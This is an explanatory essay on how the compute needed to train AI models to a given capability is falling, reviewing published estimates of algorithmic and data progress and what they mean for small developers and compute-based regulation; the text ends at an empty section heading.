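# Falling compute requirements and who can use published AI training recipes

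## Training recipes, compute and the argument from falling costs

Developers train most leading artificial intelligence models by feeding a program an enormous number of examples while an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Descriptions of how to do this often become public in papers, code and technical reports, but the computing power needed for the most capable models costs so much that only a few companies can afford it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

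Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper over time, because researchers find ways to do it with less computation and chip makers sell more computation per dollar. Smaller firms, universities and governments can eventually afford to train a model that once took the budget of a giant company. This helps competition and science, but it worries people who work on safety, since a dangerous ability is harder to contain when hundreds of groups can produce it. It also complicates regulation, since lawmakers have used amounts of computation to decide which models their rules cover.

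### What training involves and what a recipe contains

The program being trained is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Before training, staff collect text, images or other material and clean it, for instance by removing duplicates. Then, in pre-training, a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pre-training a leading model repeats this process over trillions of tokens and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

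In post-training, developers make a pretrained model useful by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage has traditionally required a lot of labour and relatively little computation, but the balance is shifting towards computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek put about a fifth of the computation for its R1 model into post-training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre.

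A training recipe is the architecture, data preparation, training steps and settings that another group would need to train a comparable model. It includes the number and width of the layers, the rules for filtering and mixing the data, the size of each update to the parameters, and the order of the post-training stages. It does not include the trained parameters. When a company publishes those, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download and run it without training anything.

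A recipe also leaves out the chips, usually the data, and the people who know how to make a large run work. Their expertise is easy to underrate. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which sets out most of the argument below, describes training at scale as a sophisticated engineering challenge and points out that computing power does not guarantee a powerful model. For example, spreading one run over more chips creates bottlenecks that leave many of them idle.

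Some recipes are much more complete than others. In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but its 2023 publication on GPT-4 included almost none of these.

### Counting the computation and putting a price on it

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into training a model. (FLOP per second, often written FLOP/s, is a different quantity: it measures how fast a chip works.)

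For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the factor of six comes from. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter per token. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only part of the network is active for any one token, and only the active parameters count towards the compute total.

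The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the rule to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The rule ignores some of the computation a model does on long texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the rule, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ they got from a detailed count.

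Calculating a training run's cost from its operation count also requires the chip's rated speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the hourly price of a chip.

cost = training compute ÷ (chip speed × share of speed used) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed here is in operations per hour, which is the FLOP/s figure multiplied by 3,600. The share matters because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

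The European Commission uses a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that a training run achieves half of it. At half the rated speed, the small model's 7.5 × 10²² FLOP would take about 42,000 chip-hours, or less than two days on a thousand chips. This would cost about $84,000 at $2 per chip-hour, a price assumed only to keep the arithmetic easy. The same assumptions put Llama 3.1 405B at around $43 million. If the chips ran at a quarter of their rated speed, both costs would double.

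These sums cover one successful training run. They leave out salaries, data and all the earlier experiments. Those experiments can cost a great deal, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute. The European Commission likewise tells developers not to count exploratory research that contributes to a model only through what people learned from it. I think these omitted experiments best show what a published recipe is worth.

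A published training recipe includes lessons from earlier failed attempts, so a group that follows it can skip many of those failures and spend closer to the cost of the final run alone.

### Scaling laws and capability levels

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. As long as model size and data grew with compute, loss fell smoothly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. This improvement was modest but consistent over many orders of magnitude, and developers could plan larger runs around it.

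A later version of the formula, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, take as their starting point, makes the mechanism easier to see:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. No model can get its loss below E, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the error from limited model size, which shrinks as N grows, and the error from limited data, which shrinks as D grows. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a larger compute budget allows a bigger model, more data, or both.

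However, users care about what a model can do, and the link from loss to useful ability is looser than the link from compute to loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how ability relates to compute on some 7,000 models. For each level of pre-training compute, it used the benchmark score that only the top 2% of models exceed. That score rose with compute along an S-shaped curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it was about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. Compute is a much weaker guide to performance on any single task, as Erben and colleagues caution, and the choice of post-training method may matter more.

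Tracking costs over time requires holding the capability level constant. A capability level is a fixed standard of performance, such as a particular benchmark score, used to compare models from different dates. Ho and colleagues measure progress this way, by tracking how the compute needed to reach a set level of performance changes over time. Algorithmic efficiency rises when better algorithms or better data reduce the compute needed.

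The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gains are uneven. In mathematics, the best attainable score for a given amount of pre-training compute kept rising, so later models needed less compute for the same result. On four of the six benchmarks, the equivalent score hardly changed from one period to the next. However, each of those comparisons covered only about the next three months, so a slow drift could easily have gone undetected.

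### The argument in steps

Pilz and colleagues describe how money is converted into compute, at a rate that depends on chips, and how compute is converted into performance, at a rate that depends on algorithms. Both rates improve, and the improvements multiply. If a capability level comes to need half the compute, and compute comes to cost half as much, reaching that level costs a quarter as much. The full argument, which starts with the publication of recipes and ends with the law, runs as follows.

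1. A training recipe becomes public, and nobody can recall it.
2. The training compute needed for a given capability level falls, by several-fold a year on Epoch AI's reading of the evidence.
3. Compute itself gets cheaper.
4. More firms and states can therefore afford to train a model at that level.
5. Some of them are less careful than the first developers were, or mean to do harm.
6. A legal threshold fixed in FLOP no longer covers them, because their training runs now fall below it.

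People disagree, sometimes widely, about how much compute requirements and the price of compute have fallen, but better data would settle most of the disagreement.

The claim about recipes is also empirical. It is close to certain that nobody can withdraw a method once others have copied it, but less clear whether the most advanced methods become public in the first place. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that the leading developers were publishing less, and that their advances were spreading mainly through leaks, staff who changed employers, and independent discovery by other groups. Such secrecy does more to delay the outcome the argument predicts than to prevent it, because a group that wants to match an older model can often make do with an older recipe.

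Affordability follows from the cost formula only if compute is the main obstacle. A cheaper training run changes little for a developer who lacks data or experienced engineers. Finding out how much these shortages hold back real groups requires looking at what such groups have built, not just at chip prices.

The argument's claim about carelessness can't be measured, because no one can observe how cautious a future developer will be. Pilz and colleagues argue that having more developers makes coordination harder and so raises the chance of accidents and misuse. Their argument doesn't require newcomers to be worse than incumbents. Suppose that every developer, old or new, has an independent 2% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with five developers and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, and the calculation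 assumes that the capability is still as dangerous when the fiftieth developer reaches it as when the first did. Someone who expects good defences by then can accept every earlier step and still not be very alarmed.

If a capability level takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when lawmakers set a threshold of 10²⁵, new models at that level will fall below the threshold once the requirement drops more than fivefold. The threshold then fails if it was meant to control a particular dangerous capability, though it can still work if it was meant to pick out the few most advanced models. Erben and colleagues add that even when the aim is to control a capability, the right correction is not obvious, because the risk it poses, and therefore the proper scope of the rules, may change as society adapts.

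## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

To estimate how fast the compute requirement falls, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many AI models. One method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them on a graph of compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly fall. The other method is to write an equation that links capability to compute and release date, fit it to all the models at once, and calculate the yearly fall from the fitted numbers.

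Drawing a line requires few assumptions but uses little of the data, since only a handful of models ever set a new low for the compute needed to reach a given score. Fitting an equation uses every model, but the answer will be inaccurate if the equation has the wrong form. Neither method observes improvements in algorithms or data directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual procedure to how economists measure productivity, where any improvement that growth in inputs can't explain is attributed to better methods.

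### The first estimate for language models

The earliest estimates came from image recognition. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt well-known classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to image-recognition results and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months.

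Ho and colleagues applied the equation method to language models in 2024. They collected over 400 models, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. Each model had a score on at least one of three text-prediction tests. Two of the tests were based on Wikipedia articles and the third on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

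They took the scaling law from the previous section and replaced its parameter count, N, and its number of training tokens, D, with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective data = D × e^(d × years)

The years count from a fixed reference date, and a and d are the rates of progress. If d were 0.7, a model would learn as much from its training tokens as a model from the year before learned from twice as many.

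Compute is proportional to N × D, so a and d add up to the yearly growth rate of "effective compute". The fitted values were about 0.06 for a and 0.9 for d. Their sum is 0.96, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every 0.72 years, or just under nine months. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation on many random resamples of the data and estimated a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

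A halving every 8.4 months is a fall of 2^(12/8.4), or 2.7-fold, per year, which people usually round to 3×. The interval converts to between 1.8× and 6.3× a year. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives almost the same range, 2–6×.)

Only the total deserves much trust. Neither a nor d differs reliably from zero on its own, because resamples with a high value for one tend to have a low value for the other. So the study doesn't show whether developers got better at using parameters or at using data. It also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

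The overall estimate held up fairly well when Ho and colleagues tried other equations. They compared about 90 versions, and the ten best together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. As a check, they also drew lines showing that compute halved every 5.9 months for models at the level of GPT-2, every 6.9 months at the level of DeepMind's Gopher, and every 14.9 months at the level of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. These results are roughly in line with the main estimate, but they vary by a factor of 2.5 depending on the reference model.

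I would be wary of applying the trend over long periods. It implies that improvements in algorithms and data between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a further 22,000-fold increase in compute, but nothing in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. That may only be because hardly anyone trained a very large language model in 2014, which leaves nothing to compare with. The study also covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

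### One scale for many benchmarks

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test, and the broader tests tend not to last. Most newer benchmarks saturate (the best models get nearly everything right) within a year or two, so no single one gives a long record. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks together. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

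score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so a computer can work out all the capabilities and difficulties together, much as a rating system can compare two chess players who have never met but have shared opponents. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

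The next step is to bring in compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, Ho, Denain and colleagues needed groups of models of different sizes that shared a recipe. They had enough data for three groups: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the most capable models at each date, leaving out those they knew were distilled, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln(compute) by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, which means using about six times as much compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls about sixfold a year.

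The weakest part of the estimate is k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. If k is lower, better recipes must account for more of the progress, so the estimate rises from 4× a year with Llama 2's k of 0.20 to 20× with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. They also redid the calculation in several other ways.

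| How they calculated it | Yearly fall in compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama groups, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from the Llama groups, models with the best recipes | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models together, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| k from all models together, models with the best recipes | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
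| Lines through narrow bands of capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

The two estimates that use all models together are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so a slope fitted across all of them includes some of the recipes' effect as well as that of compute. The sixfold estimate avoids this by using groups of models that share a recipe, so it seems more reliable, but it is based on twelve models from one company.

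### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026 Anson Ho, an author of both studies, reviewed the published estimates in a newsletter from Epoch AI. Their error bars ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's own best guess was 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he warned that it might be different on another day. Unlike the 2024 figure, this guess is meant to cover post-training as well as pre-training. The review also gives a new interval for the 2024 study, 1.5× to 64×, recalculated on updated data. The central estimate is still 3×.

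The width of Ho's interval matters a lot in practice. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, a developer could match that model with 10²³ FLOP two years from now. At 2× a year, reaching that point would take more than six and a half years, and at 50×, about 14 months.

Ho also gives a good reason to doubt the higher estimates. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model's recipe should be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two have fairly similar architectures. Ho attributes much of the improvement to better data, and some to savings that grow with the size of the training run. If most of the improvement came from data, a newcomer can't get the full saving by reading a paper on algorithms. Good data can also be expensive, and Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions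 of dollars on it.

Few new measurements appeared in the rest of 2026. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, includes no later estimate of the yearly rate. The most recent pooled figure is from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which combined four existing estimates and got about 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli was mainly interested in the cost of running models, and so gave half the weight to an estimate based on the prices of using open-weight models. One of the other three estimates counts only savings that don't depend on scale, and is far lower than the rest. Without it, the same weights would give about 3×.

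Some of these figures agree closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three of them: the 2024 study's halving time of 8 months, a guess of 4× a year (6 months) by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about 3× a year (7½ months) from the prices of open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second figure is a guess and the third concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

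*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3× to 60× per year for the fall in compute needed for a given capability. The top of that range matches an estimate of catch-up progress, which is the yearly fall in the least compute anyone has used to match an existing model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts catch-up progress at 16× to 60×, depending on the averaging method. Both 3× and 60× are central estimates with wide error bars, so the true rate could be below 3×.

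### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model released in 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

This gain from better methods at a fixed budget can be converted into a fall in the compute needed for a given score. MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute across OpenAI's other non-reasoning GPT models, and that trend can be used to estimate how much compute a developer would need to reach gpt-oss-20b's score by scaling up. If that is M times GPT-3's compute, the yearly rate is the fifth root of M, because the two models are five years apart. Epoch AI puts the yearly rate at around 2–5×, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years.

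The comparison has flaws that bias the estimate in opposite directions. OpenAI's later GPT models had better recipes as well as more compute, so the trend overstates the effect of scaling and makes the estimate too low. Two other flaws make it too high. gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it does extra computation each time it answers, which the training total leaves out. MMLU also came out a few months after GPT-3, so OpenAI could not have prepared GPT-3 for it, whereas any developer in 2025 knew the test well. Still, the gap is large, and these problems probably don't explain all of it.

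### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it or leave the model out. This most affects estimates made by fitting a line through models of similar capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues accepted lines with as few as three points, and two of their ten capability bands gave falls of 300× and 400× a year while two others gave 2×. They also describe how a short gap between releases can produce a very misleading rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 240-million-fold in a year.

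Benchmarks can be unreliable even before they saturate, because developers can train for them. If models improve faster on benchmarks than at real work, the estimates are too high. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading AI companies report results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones. This difference is small compared with frontier progress of about 0.55 units a year, and it could easily be due to chance. But the comparison can't show whether models improve faster on benchmarks in general than at real work.

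The rate also depends heavily on the task. Besides the three-month comparisons described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested another 2,400 open-weight models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, against the score limits they had already fitted for each amount of pre-training compute. The limits still held on most benchmarks, with mathematics the main exception. If compute requirements were falling by a uniform 10× a year, many of the newer models should have exceeded those limits. The limits may be unusually demanding, since each reflects the top 2% of a large number of models, but the result suggests that progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in general.

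Post-training now accounts for much of what leading developers do, but it is mostly missing from the data. Few companies publish how much compute they use for it, so nobody can fit a reliable trend. The scattered evidence suggests large gains. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. That was a single improvement, however, so it is little evidence of the yearly rate.

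Whitfill (2025) raises the most serious objection to the 2024 study in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The study's equation for effective parameters and data adjusts for efficiency only by date, so it treats every developer in a given year as equally efficient. But some developers have much better methods than others, and a developer's methods probably affect how much data and compute it chooses to use.

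The error could go in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to the data, and progress looks slower than it was. But developers with better methods might use less data because they need less to beat their rivals, which would make progress look faster than it was. Whitfill simulated both cases, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The equation estimated 16.5% a year when methods and data had a moderate positive correlation, and 93% when the correlation was equally strong but negative.

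Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overstates the rate of progress. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, the exponent that describes how fast loss falls with more data is about 0.37. The study's exponent is about 0.04. The study divides by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so Whitfill roughly calculates that the rate could be nine times too high. Effective data would then grow by about 10% a year instead of about 2.5-fold. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the mismatch and suspected that the range of their data caused it, since most of their models were of a size at which competing scaling laws are hard to tell apart. Even so, Anson Ho accepts in a 2026 review that the objection could be devastating.

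The sixfold estimate is less exposed to this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues measured the effect of compute within groups of models that shared a recipe, and they let each model have its own value of b. They still had to assume that compute helps other companies' models as much as it helps Meta's, and their results differ even among their three groups. Whitfill prefers to fix the problem with experiments in which researchers set both the compute and the algorithms, so that neither can influence the other.

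## Whether better algorithms help small developers as much as large ones

Some of the most important new methods save a smaller fraction of compute at small scales, so a small developer may gain much less from them than the published rates imply. A rate such as 3× a year means that everyone's compute goes three times as far as it did the year before only if new methods save the same fraction of compute at every scale.

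### How a saving can depend on scale

If a new recipe halves the compute needed for every capability level, it helps a developer who would have used 10¹⁸ FLOP by the same proportion as one who would have used 10²⁵. On a graph of capability against training compute, where each step along the compute axis is a tenfold increase, the old and new recipes appear as parallel rising lines, with the new one slightly to the left. The horizontal distance between them represents the reduction in compute.

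If the new recipe's line is steeper, the gap between the lines widens as compute grows. This is a scale-dependent improvement, which means that the saving grows with training compute. Suppose the lines cross at 10¹⁵ FLOP and the new one is 25% steeper. The new recipe saves nothing at the crossing point. A model that took 10²⁰ FLOP with the old recipe takes a tenth of that with the new one, and a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP takes a hundredth.

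The sixfold yearly estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues assumes that a better recipe raises b, the quality of the recipe in their equation, without changing k, the slope, so the lines for different recipes are parallel. They acknowledge that progress might change k instead, which would make the reduction in compute vary with capability level, but they left that question for future work.

### Retraining old designs

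Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether efficiency gains depend on scale by training old and new designs side by side. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain implied by the 2024 study of language models. They began with a 3.6-million-parameter version of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and put back older components one at a time, such as earlier ways of representing word order and earlier algorithms for updating the parameters. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single component changed the compute needed by as much as 4×, and most changed it far less.

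The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four components implied that the modern Transformer would be 3.43 times as efficient as one with all four reverted, but the actual figure was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Testing components one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

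They then trained several designs at a range of sizes to compare the slopes. The most important comparison was with the LSTM, a leading architecture for text before the Transformer was introduced in 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. The modern Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶. Reverting the four newer components barely changed the Transformer's slope, so those components probably save a similar fraction of compute at any scale.

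A second change, in how developers divide a compute budget, also matters more at larger scales. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers in 2020 to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from the two sets of formulas, without new training runs. It is nearly 10× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they take as the frontier for 2025. (That figure follows the trend for notable models in general, and the largest runs used far more.)

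At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over the LSTM at 21,400×. The switch from the LSTM to early Transformers contributed 846×, Chinchilla scaling nearly 10×, and everything else about 2.5×. Because these factors multiply, they compare the logarithms, and the first two changes make up 91% of the total on that scale. For 2012 to 2023 alone, ending at a frontier of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gain was 6,930×, or 2.23× a year.

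The main weakness is how far the results are extrapolated. As Epoch AI points out, the Transformer runs stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷, so a projection to 10²³ extends the results by at least five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the estimated trend become large over that range. The two measured gains imply that the Transformer's advantage grows as compute to the power of about 0.42. If the true exponent were 0.35, the advantage at 10²³ FLOP would be only about a third as large.

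Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. In earlier work, Droppo and Elibol found a steeper slope for Transformers in speech models, but Bansal and colleagues found little difference between architectures in machine translation. The claim that the gap widens is safer than any figure for 10²³ FLOP, because the gap widened within the range the experiments covered.

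The study may also understate how much the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, depends on scale. It treats them as a constant 2× improvement. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the compute saving grows with scale, to over 7× at 10²² FLOP for a well-chosen design. As a check, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another estimate of 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates disagree on the size of the saving, but both grow with scale.

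### What a small budget gains

Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains how scale dependence can distort a yearly rate. If developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept growing as the runs got bigger. The usual statistical method would then have reported steady algorithmic progress in years when there was none. In a numerical version by Gundlach and colleagues, a fixed modern design trained with more compute each year appears to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM and by 0% compared with a dense Transformer.

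A developer whose compute budget stays the same gains less from better algorithms than one at the frontier. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), estimates that algorithms became 155× more efficient at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58× a year. Over five years, that compounds to about 10-fold, compared with 55-fold at the frontier rate of 2.23× a year. An H100 chip running at half its rated speed would perform 10¹⁸ FLOP in about half an hour and 1.3 × 10²¹ in a month, so a hobbyist who trains on one chip for that long falls between the two rates.

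Even 1.58× a year overstates recent progress, because it includes the one-time switch to the Transformer. The same experiments imply a total gain of only 2.85× from 2019 to 2023, after that switch, or about 30% a year.

Gundlach also measured small-scale progress using the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The organisers publish the details of every record, and together the records amount to a gain of roughly 30-fold. The competition began only in 2024, but it started from a GPT-2-style model, so Gundlach treats the whole gain as a proxy for progress from 2019 to 2026. That is about 1.6× a year, with data and model size held fixed.

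The match with 1.58× is partly coincidence. The two estimates cover different periods, and for the years they share, 2019 to 2023, the speedrun method gives a gain of 6.77× while the retraining experiments give 2.85×. Some of the winning tricks probably work only in this contest, and Gundlach relied on AI models to estimate the compute behind each record. Still, the speedrun is evidence that small developers have kept benefiting from better algorithms since the Transformer arrived.

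Byrnes's own estimate is lower. Byrnes credits changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, with probably less than 10× in total, or roughly 30% a year. The estimate relies heavily on the retraining experiments, with rough guesses added for methods they left out, so it is not independent support for them. It excludes better data and methods for handling long texts, both of which Byrnes considers important.

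The essay also challenges the guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 4× gain per year, which would amount to a 16,000-fold gain over seven years of work with Transformers. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and the connections between them become a bottleneck, so the chips run at 40% of their rated speed instead of 60%. Its engineers then restore the speed to 60%. The company might record a 1.5× efficiency gain, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice. The fix would not help a developer with eight chips, who never had the bottleneck.

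How much compute a group can save in matching an existing model depends on which methods the original developer had already used. A group trying to match a Transformer from 2023 can't save compute by abandoning LSTMs, because the original developer had already done so. Only later improvements reduce the compute it needs. If these are mostly small, compute requirements will fall more slowly than the frontier rate suggests. But a new architecture whose performance improves faster with added compute could sharply reduce the compute needed to match the largest models, while saving little for tiny ones.

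Some improvements help small training runs more than large ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual algorithm for updating parameters, with ten alternatives. The best alternative sped up training by 1.4× for models with 100 million parameters but by only 1.1× for models with 1.2 billion. Many of the larger speedups reported in earlier papers came from comparing a new method with a badly tuned AdamW. Adjusting just the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made a 100-million-parameter model based on the GPT-3 recipe train up to twice as fast. A small group may therefore gain more from careful tuning than from a new algorithm.

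### Better data as a rival explanation

The retraining experiments kept the data fixed and measured how well models predicted ordinary web text, so they could easily have missed gains from data chosen to teach particular skills. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that such data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also points to the Phi models, which improved at a fixed size and compute budget, and to Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies with revenues of around $1 billion each.

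None of this is strong evidence on its own. Qwen3 had more data as well as better data, and the amount spent on data doesn't show how much compute the data saves. Millidge admits that the argument rests mainly on experience and proposes testing it directly by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tested combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Each run used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that budget, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

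Together, the newest data and recipe gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. The compute savings therefore don't fully multiply, although the study describes the two gains as mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The benchmarks were fairly easy, and the runs were too small to capture much of the benefit of scale-dependent methods.

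Gundlach accepts that data matters but attributes much of the gain to how developers use it. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, whereas later replications mostly used each piece of text once. With a larger dataset of the same quality, OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 far more efficiently. Gundlach suspects that better data quality alone accounted for a 2–4× gain over the period. Including all the effects of data raises the speedrun estimate from 1.6× to around 2.2× a year.

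Careful data selection probably also helps small developers more than large ones. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the closest matches. This reduced the compute needed 2.1-fold compared with a strong public dataset and 4.7-fold compared with unfiltered text. Small models did best with very strict selection, and the best share of text to keep rose from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³ FLOP.

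Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that the advantage of filtering training data can disappear with enough compute. They trained models of different sizes on a small sample of the web, using the raw text and five filtered versions. The filtered versions produced better models at low compute, but the raw text produced better ones once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. For a full web crawl of 240 trillion tokens, they project that this might happen at around 10³⁰ FLOP. No training run has come close to that, so filtering is still worthwhile even for the largest developers.

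### When the recipe is public but the data are private

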